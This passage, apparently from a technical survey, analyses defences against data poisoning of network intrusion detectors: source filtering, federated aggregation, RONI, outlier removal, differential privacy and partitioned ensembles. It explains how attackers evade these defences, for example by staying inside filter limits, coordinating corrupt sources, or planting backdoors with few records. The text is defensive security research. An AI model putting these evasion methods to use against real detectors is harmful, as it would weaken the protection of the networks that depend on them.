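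Both limits apply to detectors that always give the same verdict on the same input. A detector that flips a coin for the disputed flow is wrong half the time, whichever rule is true. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that random verdicts can halve the first limit and lower the second from $2\eta$ to $1.5\eta$, and that a learner can't do better without knowing how common each kind of input is. This is little use in security, because an attacker whose flow gets through half the time can send it again.

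Blanc also points out that the worst case arises only when an input appears many times in the data. Without such inputs, an ordinary detector can do as well as a random one. Network traffic often contains many near-identical flows, so operators can't rely on this exception.

These are worst-case results, and a real attacker may not find a suitable flow to dispute. But even a small error rate can make a detector useless when so few flows are hostile.

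### Why it helps to keep the sources apart

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, showed that the limit disappears if the learner keeps each source's data separate, fewer than half of the sources are corrupt, and the honest sources all draw from the same distribution.

Suppose ten sources supply 1,000 records each, and two of the sources are corrupt. One kind of hostile flow makes up 12.5% of genuine traffic, so the eight honest sources supply about 1,000 correctly labelled examples of it. The attacker fills half of the 2,000 corrupt records with the same kind of flow labelled benign, and the rest with ordinary traffic.

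After pooling, the learner has about 1,000 examples with each label and can do no better than chance. If each example is tagged with its source, the learner can use the fact that eight sources label the flow hostile and two label it benign.

Konstantinov and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that pooling forfeits the advantage. Let $a$ be the share of sources that are corrupt. For any learner that merges the data before training, there is some distribution of traffic and some attack for which

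$$\text{error} > \frac{a}{8(1-a)}$$

with a probability above 1/20. With two of ten sources corrupt, the right-hand side is 0.2/6.4, or about 3.1%. The proof allows some slack, and a wrong guess in the example above would cost 12.5%. The theorem holds for any number of records per source. It also covers training methods designed to be robust, as long as they start from merged data.

### The discrepancy filter

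Konstantinov and colleagues' learner begins by measuring how much the sources disagree. Let $\hat R_i(h)$ be the share of source $i$'s records that a rule $h$ gets wrong. The discrepancy between sources $i$ and $j$ is the largest difference that any rule can produce:

$$d(i,j) = \max_h \big|\hat R_i(h) - \hat R_j(h)\big|$$

In the example, a rule that labels all genuine traffic correctly makes no errors on an honest source but gets half of a corrupt source's records wrong, so the discrepancy between the two sources is at least 0.5.

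The learner then takes three steps:

1. It computes the discrepancy between every pair of sources.
2. It keeps a source only if its discrepancy with at least half of the others is below a threshold.
3. It merges the sources it has kept and trains on them as usual.

The threshold allows for chance, because a rule's error rate on $m$ random records will differ somewhat from its true error rate. Statistical theory gives a limit $s$ that this difference is unlikely to exceed. The error rates on two honest sources may be off in opposite directions, so the threshold is the sum of their limits. It shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$.

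Honest sources are in the majority and lie close to one another, so with high probability the filter keeps them all. Fewer than half of the other sources are corrupt, so a corrupt source passes the filter only if it is close to at least one honest source. Every rule then has nearly the same error rate on that source's data as on honest data, so training on it does little harm. The learner doesn't need to know how many sources are corrupt.

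The resulting detector's error rate exceeds that of the best available rule by an amount of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{km}} + \frac{a}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of honest sources, $m$ is the number of records per source, and $a$ is again the corrupt share. The first term is what the learner could achieve with the honest data alone, and the second is what the attack adds. Both go to zero as $m$ grows. If the attacker inspects all the data before choosing which sources to corrupt, $\sqrt[4]{a}$ replaces $a$ in the second term, though Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that a better proof would remove this difference.

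They conclude that an honest organisation gains by sharing data even if some of the others are malicious. This is true when $a$ is small, but the constants that the formula leaves out are important. In their more detailed bound, the constant in the second term is three times the constant in the first. Ignoring smaller terms, the guaranteed excess error is $1/\sqrt{k} + 3a$ times what an honest source could guarantee by training on its own data. For ten sources, this gives:

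| Corrupt sources | Guaranteed excess error, compared with training alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 95% |
| 3 | 128% |

The actual error may be much lower than these upper limits, but once two of the ten members are corrupt, the guarantee gives an honest organisation almost no reason to join.

The theory also does not account for computing time, and the rule whose error differs most between the two datasets is hard to find. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, approximated it by reversing every label in one dataset and training a classifier on both together. A classifier that does well on this mixture has low error on one dataset's original labels and high error on the other's, and the discrepancy measures this gap.

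### What the filter can miss

Adding more sources doesn't make up for having little data in each. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that for any learner and any number of sources, there is a case in which the error exceeds $a/(8m)$ with probability above 1/20, where $a$ is the fraction of sources that are corrupt and $m$ is the number of samples in each source.

Suppose 20 of 100 sources are corrupt, and one kind of attack is so rare that only 20 of the 80 honest sources have an example of it, with one flow each. The attacker puts one such flow, labelled benign, into each of the 20 corrupt sources. Apart from this one label, these sources look like honest ones, and a vote among sources on how to label this attack is tied at 20 each. With 1,000 sources in the same proportions, the vote is still tied, at 200 each. But if every source supplies ten times as much data, nearly all the honest sources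 will have examples and will outvote the corrupt ones.

This weakness matters for rare attacks such as Heartbleed. Suppose ten sources had each supplied an equal share of the 1.7 million flows in the corrected CIC-IDS2017. One corrupt source could add the 12 mislabelled copies that outnumber Heartbleed's 11 genuine flows. This would change any rule's error rate on that source's data by at most about 0.007 percentage points, while chance alone makes honest samples of this size differ by about 0.24 points, so the filter would keep the source. The theorem would still hold even if the detector missed every Heartbleed flow, because missing them adds almost nothing to the overall error rate.

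Corrupt sources can also do more damage by working together. In *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026) studied methods that score each source and discard the worst, a group in which they include the discrepancy filter. They tested these methods on the simple problem of estimating the averages of $d$ normally distributed measurements. In the worst case, corrupt sources cause an error of order $a\sqrt{d/m}$, while the theoretical lower bound is of order $a/\sqrt{m}$. With 80 measurements, the first is about nine times the second.

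Corrupt sources that coordinate can shift the result without any of them being an outlier. By chance, each honest source's averages miss the true values by a total distance of about $\sqrt{d/m}$, but these errors point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out. The attacker can make each of his sources miss by the same distance in the same direction, so their errors add up.

Tian and colleagues' method avoids most of this extra error by checking the sources together for signs of coordination. Their result against scoring methods applies to estimating averages with at least as many measurements as sources, so the extra error may be different for a real detector.

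### When honest sources differ

The discrepancy filter's guarantee assumes that all honest sources draw their data from the same distribution, but traffic differs between real networks. In the worked example of pooling, attacks made up 10% of one network's flows and 90% of the other's. A rule that flags everything is wrong about 90% of the first network's flows and 10% of the second's, so their discrepancy is at least 80 percentage points even if both are honest. Balancing the shares of attacks would remove this difference but not other differences between the networks' traffic.

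If nine offices and a factory share data, the filter will probably discard the factory's. The factory then gets a detector trained on office traffic, and the offices lose any examples of attacks that only the factory has seen. If all ten networks are very different, the filter may discard all of their data. The operator can raise the threshold to keep data from unusual networks, but this also lets more harmful data from an attacker through.

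Better filters can't fully solve the problem of corrupt sources. *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* (Qiao, 2018) proves that no learner can guarantee a single detector that works for every honest source, even with unlimited data. Suppose only two networks carry a certain kind of flow, and one labels it hostile while the other labels it benign. One of them is corrupt, but the data would look the same whichever one it was, and no other source has flows of this kind to compare. A shared detector has to choose one label, and if it chooses wrongly, it misclassifies all such flows on the honest network.

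Separate detectors avoid this dilemma, because each network can have one that fits its own labels. Qiao's method also saves data compared with having every network learn alone:

1. It looks for a rule that fits all the data from at least 90% of the networks.
2. It tests this rule on fresh data from each network, and the networks for which it works well adopt it.
3. It repeats the search with the remaining networks.
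4. Once corrupt networks could make up more than a tenth of those remaining, each remaining network learns from its own data alone.

For $n$ networks, a fraction $\eta$ of them corrupt, the method needs about $\eta n + \ln n$ times as much data as one network would need alone, ignoring constants. With 100 networks, two of them corrupt, this is about seven times, compared with 100 times if all of them learned separately. But the method has to try different combinations of networks, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of networks. Qiao conjectures that no fast method can save much data.

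Qiao still assumes that honest networks would give the same flow the same label. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) does not make that assumption. It argues for keeping each source's data in a separate sandbox, but warns that a learner is easier to poison when honest sources label things differently.

Tian and colleagues quantify the effect of such differences. Let $h$ be the typical distance between the best settings for one honest source and the best settings for all of them together. The error in a shared model's settings can't in general be smaller than a constant times $\sqrt{a}\,h$, however much data there is. Because of the square root, even a small corrupt share $a$ has a large effect. The factor $\sqrt{a}$ is already 0.1 when $a$ is 1%, and it is 0.45 when $a$ is 20%.

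An attacker may be able to poison a detector using only genuine records. *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) describes one such attack. Whenever a corrupt source has to supply a record, the attacker draws one from the source's real data, simulates the rest of the training and checks whether the finished detector would misjudge his target. If it would, he submits the record. Otherwise he draws another. If the source's original data is correctly labelled, so is every record he submits.

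An attacker who controls $c$ of $N$ sources and can influence a share $p$ of what each one sends can raise the error on his target by an amount of order $pc/N$. The guaranteed effect is modest. If the detector would misjudge the target in half of all possible training runs, full control of two of ten sources raises that share to about 52.5%. He gains nothing if the detector would judge the target correctly whatever genuine data it received. Even so, the attack shows that checking labels isn't enough to make a source safe.

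### Weighting sources by a trusted reference set

An operator with a small body of data known to be clean can compare each source with that instead of with the other sources. This is the method of Konstantinov and Lampert, and it doesn't need an honest majority. If $d_i$ is the discrepancy between source $i$ and the trusted reference set, and $m_i$ is the number of records from source $i$, their method chooses weights $w_i$ that add up to 1 and minimise

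$$\sum_i w_i d_i + \lambda \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{w_i^2}{m_i}}$$

The first term favours sources that resemble the reference set. The second favours spreading the weight over as much data as possible, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The operator chooses $\lambda$ by testing values on the reference set.

Setting the derivative to zero gives source $i$ a weight proportional to $m_i(\nu - d_i)$ if its discrepancy $d_i$ is below a cutoff $\nu$, and no weight otherwise. A larger $\lambda$ raises the cutoff. For example, if the cutoff is 0.20, three equally large sources with discrepancies of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40 get weights of 60%, 40% and 0%.

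Konstantinov and Lampert first tried this on customer reviews of 957 products. The task was to classify reviews of one product as positive or negative, using 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of the others. Nobody had corrupted the data, but many of the products had little to do with each other.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Weighting by the reference set | 28.9% |
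| Rescaling each source's features, then pooling | 29.8% |
| Training on the reference set alone | 30.1% |
| Pooling everything | 31.2% |
| Taking the median of the sources' predictions | 32.5% |

Data from 956 other products lowered the error by only 1.2 points compared with using the trusted reviews alone, but pooling the same data raised it.

In a second experiment, they corrupted sources deliberately. They had 59 untrusted sources and one reference set, each with 500 animal images, and trained classifiers for 85 attributes, such as whether the animal was black. They corrupted the images or labels in six ways, which gave 510 comparisons for each number of corrupt sources. This table counts the comparisons in which weighting was clearly better than another method:

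| Corrupt sources | Better than pooling | Better than the median of predictions | Better than the reference set alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 59 | 115 | 47 | 505 |
| 30 of 59 | 370 | 336 | 487 |
| 50 of 59 | 468 | 504 | 442 |
| 59 of 59 | 484 | 499 | 0 |

None of the other comparisons in the table showed a clear difference. The median works poorly once most of the sources are corrupt, whereas weighting falls back on the reference set.

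However, the corruption was crude and included shuffled labels, blurred images and swapped colours. None of it was designed to evade the weighting. An attacker who mixed a few poisoned records into ordinary data would keep a low discrepancy and therefore a high weight.

In intrusion detection, the method may give the most useful sources the least weight. A reference set from the protected network will contain plenty of benign traffic but few attacks. Operators usually want outside data because it contains attacks they haven't seen, and such data will look different from the reference set. Applying the method only to the benign records would avoid this problem but leave the attack records unchecked.

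### Federated detectors

Organisations are often unwilling to share their traffic. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the detector on its own data and sends only the change in the model's weights, called an update, to a central server. The server combines the updates and sends out the new model, and the participants train again. This keeps the sources separate, but the server can't inspect their data. A corrupt participant can also send any update it likes, without having to poison any records.

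The standard way to combine updates is to average them, giving more weight to participants with more data. An average has no protection against extreme values. Suppose that eight honest participants propose changing one weight by 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, and that two corrupt ones both propose −9. With equal weights, the average is −1.0, so the model moves in the wrong direction. There are three common alternatives:

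- The median takes the middle value for each weight separately.
- The trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest.
- Krum, a method from 2017, chooses one participant's whole update. If there are $n$ participants and up to $f$ may be corrupt, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and picks the update with the smallest total.

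In the example, the median is 0.95. The trimmed mean is also 0.95 if the server discards two values at each end. Krum picks one of the updates of 1.0, because that update's six nearest neighbours are all between 0.8 and 1.2.

An attacker can do better by staying within the range of honest values. If both corrupt participants propose 0.8 instead of −9, the median is still 0.95, and their values no longer stand out. A shift of 0.05 is small for one weight, but the attacker can cause similar shifts in thousands of weights and repeat them every round. Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) report in *BRFID* that earlier researchers have designed attacks that get around both Krum and the median under some conditions.

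These methods also can't distinguish a malicious participant from one that is just different. Suppose the two unusual participants are honest factories whose traffic requires a change of 3. The median is then 1.05 and Krum still picks an office's update, so the factories have almost no influence. Averaging would give 1.4.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how much such differences reduce the number of corrupt participants a server can tolerate. They compare the gradients of the honest participants, where a gradient gives the direction and rate at which a participant's penalty changes with the model's weights. If $g_i$ is participant $i$'s gradient and $g$ is the average over the honest participants, they assume that

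$$\text{average of } \|g_i - g\|^2 \;\leq\; G^2 + B^2\|g\|^2$$

$G$ measures the disagreement that remains even at the best shared model, and $B$ measures how fast disagreement grows further away from it. With identical data, a server can tolerate any corrupt share below one half. In general, the share has to be below $1/(2+B^2)$. Even then, the shared model's penalty can exceed the best possible by at least

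$$\frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}$$

where $\mu$ describes how sharply the penalty curves. With two of ten participants corrupt, this gives:

| $B^2$ | Corrupt share that no method can tolerate | Minimum excess penalty, in units of $G^2/8\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 1 |
| 3 | 20% | no limit |

The proof resembles Qiao's. It constructs two groups of participants that contradict each other, either of which could be the corrupt one, so any model the server chooses does badly in one of the two cases. Like Qiao's, the result concerns the worst case. In one of Allouah and colleagues' experiments, a robust method learned a useful model even though three participants attacked and the seven honest ones each held a single, different data point.

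### A poisoning experiment on a federated detector

Muallem and colleagues simulated a poisoning attack on a federated intrusion detector with three participants, using CIC-IDS2017. For each type of network attack in the dataset, one participant received 60% of the flows and all three shared the rest. Each participant trained a random forest of 100 trees, and the server combined all 300 trees by vote. One corrupt participant reversed a randomly chosen share of its labels.

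| Labels reversed | Accuracy of the combined detector | Accuracy of the corrupt participant's own forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| 40% | 99.94% | 97.65% |
| 60% | 99.96% | 84.33% |

The combined detector hardly changed, because the 200 honest trees outvoted the 100 corrupt ones. Muallem and colleagues attribute this to the voting and expect averaged updates to be more vulnerable, but they haven't tested them yet.

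The vote also protects against some attacks better than others. If all 100 corrupt trees classify an attack as benign, only 51 of the 200 honest trees need to do the same for the attack to be missed. That many honest trees will rarely be wrong about a common attack, but they may be wrong about a rare one whose examples went mostly to the corrupt participant, and overall accuracy wouldn't show those errors.

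Muallem and colleagues propose using the last column as a warning sign. The server would test each participant's model on a shared set of clean data and investigate any model that did much worse than the others. At 40% reversed labels, the gap was already more than two percentage points.

However, the forest's 84% accuracy with 60% of the labels reversed at random is puzzling. Most of the labels were then wrong, so a forest that follows the majority should misjudge nearly everything. The paper doesn't explain this, and the results come from a single simulation, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

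The warning sign would probably also work less well outside the simulation. All three participants had data from the same testbed and at least some examples of every common attack, so the honest models scored almost perfectly on the shared test. An honest detector can lose far more accuracy on another network's traffic than the corrupt participant's forest lost here, so a server using this test across very different networks would flag honest participants as corrupt. The test would also miss a backdoor, which hardly affects accuracy on clean data.

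There is little other evidence on federated detectors. Muallem and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found that adversarial robustness was the main gap in the field. They also describe a defence by Yang and colleagues that gives participants trust scores. It raised accuracy on poisoned CIC-IDS2017 data from 84.3% to 97.1%, but it assumes that all participants have similar data, so the result doesn't show whether trust scores can distinguish malicious participants from honest ones with unusual data.

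The operator can also test each participant's data by its discrepancy from a trusted reference set, and Konstantinov and Lampert explain how to compute this without collecting anyone's data. If the operator can share the reference set, each participant calculates its own discrepancy and reports it. Because a corrupt participant could lie, Konstantinov and Lampert suggest running the calculation in protected hardware. If the reference set has to stay private, the server can search for the rule with the largest difference by asking participants for gradients, which a corrupt participant could also falsify.

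### Giving each participant its own detector

The server has less need to decide who is malicious if it doesn't force everyone to use the same model. In Tian and colleagues' method, the server combines the participants' gradients into a robust shared gradient $g$. Participant $i$ then compares $g$ with its own gradient $g_i$. If the two are within a distance $\lambda$ of each other, it uses $g$. Otherwise it uses

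$$g + \left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\|g_i - g\|}\right)(g_i - g)$$

which lies on the line between the two, at a distance $\lambda$ from its own gradient. An office with typical traffic therefore learns from the whole group, while a factory mostly follows its own data. Whatever the corrupt participants send, they can't move anyone's step by more than $\lambda$ from what that participant's own data calls for.

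The same limit applies to what honest factories contribute. A factory that has never seen a new attack can learn about it only from the others, and a smaller $\lambda$ reduces how much it can learn from them.

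## Filtering training data and limiting the influence of each record

An operator who has only one source, or can't tell which of several is corrupt, has to protect the detector record by record. One way is sanitisation, which removes suspicious records before training. The other is to keep every record but train the detector so that no single record can change its output much.

### Testing what each record does

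In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed judging a record by the harm it does. They called their method RONI, for Reject On Negative Impact, and built it for SpamBayes, an email filter that learns how strongly each word suggests spam. For each new email, RONI takes four steps:

1. It draws 20 training emails and 50 validation emails at random from those the operator already has.
2. It trains SpamBayes on the 20 emails, then again on the 20 plus the new one.
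3. It counts how many more validation emails SpamBayes gets wrong after training on the new email.
4. It averages this count over five random draws and rejects the new email if the average is too high.

One test of RONI used a dictionary attack, in which the attacker sends spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words so that SpamBayes learns to treat them as signs of spam. When these emails made up 1% of the training data, one version of the attack made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate email. RONI caught every attack email and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Training on an attack email reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam.

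This test was easy because an email with most of the words in the language affects nearly everything SpamBayes has learned, and it was one of only 21 training emails. A single network flow has a fixed set of features and can't affect a detector nearly as much.

RONI failed against a focused attack, which uses words from a particular message the attacker wants blocked. The harm appears only when that message arrives, so the validation emails don't reveal it. Poisoning aimed at a rare network attack would escape detection in the same way. In the corrected CIC-IDS2017, about one flow in 156,000 is Heartbleed, so a small random validation set will almost never contain one and won't show the harm from training on a Heartbleed flow labelled benign.

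*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes a similar failure on Drebin's Android malware. StingRay, an attack meant to change the verdict on one chosen app, succeeded about half the time. RONI often timed out, and it detected no poisoned records in the 97 successful attacks where it finished.

The validation data may also be poisoned. If 1% of the operator's emails are poisoned, about half of all draws of 70 emails contain at least one. If the 20 training emails already include a dictionary email, it has done most of the damage, so another one looks harmless because it adds little. False labels in the validation set are worse, because they cause a detector's correct classifications to be counted as errors.

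A trusted reference set avoids this, but Koh, Steinhardt and Liang point out in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) that an operator with plenty of trusted data could train on that alone, while one with little may reject good records just because they look different from it.

### Voting among time slices

An anomaly detector is trained without labels, so the operator can't count its errors on validation data. *Casting out Demons*, by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, instead relies on the assumption that any one attack appears only briefly in a long recording. If the operator trains a separate model on each short slice of the recording, only a few models will have learned to treat the attack as normal, and the rest can outvote them.

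Let $L_i(P)$ be 1 if model $i$ finds packet $P$ abnormal and 0 if it doesn't. The packet's score is

$$\text{score}(P) = \frac{\sum_i w_i L_i(P)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weights $w_i$ are either all equal or proportional to the number of packets in each slice. The operator keeps a packet for training if its score is at most a threshold $V$.

Cretu and colleagues tried this in 2008 on 500 hours of real traffic to three hosts. They split the first 300 hours into three-hour slices and trained a model on each. These 100 models voted on the packets from the next 100 hours, and the researchers trained the final detector on the packets that passed. They tested it on the last 100 hours. They used two existing detectors, Anagram and Payl, which both examine byte sequences in packets.

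| Detector and host | Recall, unfiltered | Recall, filtered | False positives, unfiltered | False positives, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% | 76.8% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
| Payl, lists | 64.2% | 86.5% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

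Anagram caught nothing at first because its training traffic contained the same attacks on web forums as the test traffic. The filter removed them, although Cretu and colleagues chose the value of $V$ that gave the best detection. False alarms were still a problem. On the www host, a false alarm rate of 0.34% over 656,000 packets means about 2,200 false alarms, compared with 70 attack packets.

The filter itself causes some of the increase in false alarms because it also removes rare but harmless traffic from the training data. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* reports that this kind of vote rejected every training record on Drebin.

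An attacker can defeat the vote by repeating his packet across enough slices. Suppose it appears in a share $p$ of the slices, and the models trained on those slices accept it. If all models' votes have equal weight, the packet's score is $1-p$, so it passes the filter if $p \geq 1-V$. At $V = 0.35$ he has to reach 65 of the 100 slices, which could take as little as one packet every three hours for eight days. Cretu and colleagues tested an extreme case by putting one attack packet into every slice and into the traffic the models voted on. Anagram's recall fell from 100% to between 29% and 38% on the three hosts.

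Cretu and colleagues suggested that organisations exchange models of the traffic they find abnormal. A packet that has become common on one network would still look abnormal on the others, so an attacker would have to poison all of them at the same time. But a corrupt participant could then report legitimate traffic as abnormal and get it removed elsewhere. The researchers therefore proposed sending disputed traffic to a closely monitored copy of the server to check whether it is an attack. One monitoring system slowed a server by at least 20%, and another made it about 45 times slower.

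### Removing outliers

Many filters skip the trial training and remove records that look unusual. Koh and colleagues tested five:

| Filter | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Distance | Records far from the average of their class |
| Slab | Records far from that average along the line joining the two class averages |
| Loss | Records that a model trained on all the data fits badly |
| Subspace | Records that the data's main patterns explain badly, as in the PCA detectors |
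| Nearest neighbour | Records far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

Each filter discarded the most unusual 5% of each class, while the attacker added poisoned data equal to only 3% of the clean data. Earlier attacks failed against these filters, so Koh and colleagues designed new attacks that took them into account.

Koh and colleagues first tried placing poisoned records close together. If six records are identical, each has a fifth-nearest neighbour at distance zero, so the nearest-neighbour filter keeps them all. Concentrating the records doesn't weaken the attack much, if at all. They proved that against a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression, an attacker needs only two distinct records, one per class, each repeated as often as necessary. The proof assumes that the filter's limits stay fixed and that any point between two permitted records is also permitted.

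Their second idea was to calculate the filters' limits and stay inside them. This is fairly simple for the distance filter, because adding 3% to the data hardly moves the class averages. The loss filter is harder to evade because its limits depend on a model trained on the poisoned data. The attacker gets around this by first choosing the faulty classifier he wants, $\theta^*$, which should misclassify many test records but few training records. Leaving aside the penalty for complicated rules, training will produce $\theta^*$ if the slope of the total loss is zero there:

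$$\sum_{z \in \text{clean}} \nabla L(z,\theta^*) + \sum_{z \in \text{poisoned}} \nabla L(z,\theta^*) = 0$$

The attacker can calculate the sum of the clean gradients in advance, so he only has to find permitted records whose gradients cancel it. He also requires $\theta^*$ to fit these records well so that they pass the loss filter. He no longer has to retrain the classifier after every change, which makes the attack much faster. It reached 17% error on the Enron spam data in 27 seconds, while an attack based on influence functions took nearly five hours.

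The table shows the damage when the attacker added 3%. The digits test used only the distance and loss filters.

| Dataset | Clean training records | Poisoned records | Error before | Error after, despite filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam) | 4,137 | about 124 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 750 | 12% | 29% |
| Digits, ten classes | 60,000 | 1,800 | 7.5% | at least 13.7% |

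These attackers knew the training data, the filters and the test data. The strongest attack on the Enron dataset still raised the error to 19% when the attacker did not know the test data. The loss filter worked much better when the operator trained the classifier in a way the attacker did not expect, so keeping the training method secret may help. All the classifiers were linear, and none of the data was network traffic.

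A stronger penalty for complicated rules didn't help either. It generally increased the damage under the distance filter, whereas Demontis and colleagues had found that such penalties made classifiers more robust. Koh and colleagues note that the Demontis tests used no filters and had few training records relative to the number of features. In the Koh tests, a strong penalty made it harder for the classifier to fit both the clean and the poisoned records, and it fit the clean ones less well.

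For malware, *PBP* (2024) points to the backdoor attacks of Severi and colleagues as evidence that anomaly detection doesn't fully protect classifiers.

Outlier filters can also remove genuine examples of rare attacks, because these are outliers too. The corrected CIC-IDS2017 contains 171,634 denial-of-service flows but only 887 flows of Heartbleed, Infiltration, web attacks and botnets combined. A filter that discards the most unusual 5% of hostile flows removes more than 8,600 of them. These could include all 887 of the rare flows, even if most were denial-of-service flows. Having an analyst check the flagged flows instead of deleting them would avoid this, but 8,600 flows is a lot to check.

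### Adding noise to the training

Differential privacy limits the influence of each record on the trained model. Researchers devised it to protect the people whose data a model learns from, but the limit also applies to poisoned records, and the operator doesn't have to decide which records are bad.

The operator adds random noise to the training, so the same data can produce many different detectors. Let $M(D)$ be the random detector trained on dataset $D$. The training is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record,

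$$P(M(D') \in S) \leq e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D) \in S)$$

Here $S$ can be any set of detectors, such as all those that miss a certain attack. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more protection but requires more noise.

Suppose an attacker changes $k$ records. He could make the same changes one at a time, which gives a chain of datasets $D_0, D_1, \dots, D_k$ that starts with the clean data. Each step multiplies the probability by at most $e^\varepsilon$, so

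$$P(M(D_k) \in S) \leq e^{\varepsilon} P(M(D_{k-1}) \in S) \leq \dots \leq e^{k\varepsilon} P(M(D_0) \in S)$$

Take $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a detector that has a 1% chance of missing a certain attack after training on clean data:

| Records changed | Largest factor | Highest possible chance of missing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 30 | 20 | 20% |
| 50 | 148 | 99.3% |

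The guarantee is strong against ten changed records but practically worthless against 50. In the last row, 148 times 1% is more than 100%, so that limit is useless. The 99.3% comes from applying the definition to detectors that catch the attack, whose 99% probability also can't shrink by more than a factor of 148.

The factor depends on the number of poisoned records, not on the size of the dataset. The smallest backdoor that Spelter and colleagues planted for brute-force attacks took about 130 flows, and at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the factor for 130 records is about 440,000. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 would reduce it to 3.7. A small $\varepsilon$ is easier to use with a large dataset, because the same amount of noise affects the result less when more records determine it.

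Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved a bound of this kind for the attacker's average cost, which measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. Dividing this cost by $\tau$ requires changing at least $(\ln \tau)/\varepsilon$ records. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that means at least seven records to halve it and 24 to cut it to a tenth. Many practical methods use a weaker form of differential privacy that allows a small extra probability $\delta$ on top of the factor, and the bound for this form no longer rules out an attacker fully reaching the goal.

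Ma and colleagues then attacked two methods of adding the noise. Output perturbation trains a model as usual and then adds random numbers to its weights. Objective perturbation adds a random term to the quantity that training minimises. The attacker knew all the training data and how the noise was generated, but not the random values the operator would draw. He selected the most promising records and changed them step by step, following the gradient of his expected attack loss.

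On 317 artificial records with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, changing ten records had little effect, but the attack became more effective as the number changed rose from 20 to 100. A second test used the medical records of 310 patients, and the attacker wanted the model to classify ten similar patients with spinal abnormalities as healthy. The attack succeeded against both kinds of noise by changing up to 100 records, nearly a third of the data. In a third test, on 1,598 wines with weaker protection ($\varepsilon = 1$), changing 100 records (6.3%) was enough to make the model substantially overrate a poor wine.

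The attacks always did less damage than the bound allows. Ma and colleagues suggest that the bound may be too pessimistic for these training methods, or that better attacks exist. An operator therefore can't assume more protection than the bound guarantees.

Noise also lowers accuracy, and Strobel and Shokri reported that small groups lose the most. The definition of differential privacy makes this loss unavoidable for rare attacks, because it limits the influence of genuine records as strictly as that of poisoned ones. Suppose a detector would have a 1% chance of flagging Heartbleed if other records replaced all 11 Heartbleed flows in its training data. With those 11 flows and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, its chance is at most $e^{1.1}$ times as high, or 3%. It would need at least 45 genuine Heartbleed flows to reach 90%.

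Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.5 would let the detector learn from 11 flows, but ten poisoned records would then have as much influence as 50 did before. No setting lets the detector learn from 11 genuine records while ignoring 11 false ones, because the noise masks both equally.

### Splitting the data among many models

A partitioned ensemble limits influence without adding noise:

1. The operator divides the training data into separate parts, so that each record belongs to only one part.
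2. He trains one model on each part.
3. The models vote on each new input, and the majority decides the verdict.

A poisoned record can affect only the model trained on its part, so it can change at most one vote. This holds only if adding a record does not move other records to different parts. The operator can ensure this by assigning each record to a part according to its hash, a short code computed from the record's contents.

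Suppose there are 101 models, and 80 call a flow hostile while 21 call it benign. The margin is 59 votes. Each vote that changes sides reduces the margin by two, so after 29 changes the result is 51 to 50 and the flow still counts as hostile. A thirtieth change would reverse the verdict. The verdict is therefore certified against 29 poisoned records, however the attacker designs them. In general, with an odd number of models and two labels, the certificate is

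$$\left\lfloor \frac{\text{votes for the winner} - \text{votes for the loser}}{2} \right\rfloor$$

A unanimous vote of 101 gives a certificate of 50, and a vote of 51 to 50 gives none. These figures count records that the attacker adds, removes or relabels. If the attacker replaces a record, the new one may land in another part and affect a second model, so a vote of 80 to 21 is certified against only 14 replacements.

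The certificate doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so the operator needs more models to withstand more poisoned records. A certificate against 130 poisoned flows requires at least 261 models that all agree. If 13 million flows are split among them, each model gets about 50,000, which is plenty for common attacks.

Rare attacks are again the problem. Eleven Heartbleed flows can reach at most 11 of the 101 parts, so at least 90 models are trained without one. Unless Heartbleed resembles some other attack, most models will classify it as benign, and the certificate will then guarantee a wrong verdict. If the hash distributes examples at random, about 70 Heartbleed flows are needed to reach more than half of the parts. Copying the rare flows into every part would solve this, but an attacker's record labelled as Heartbleed would then also reach every model.

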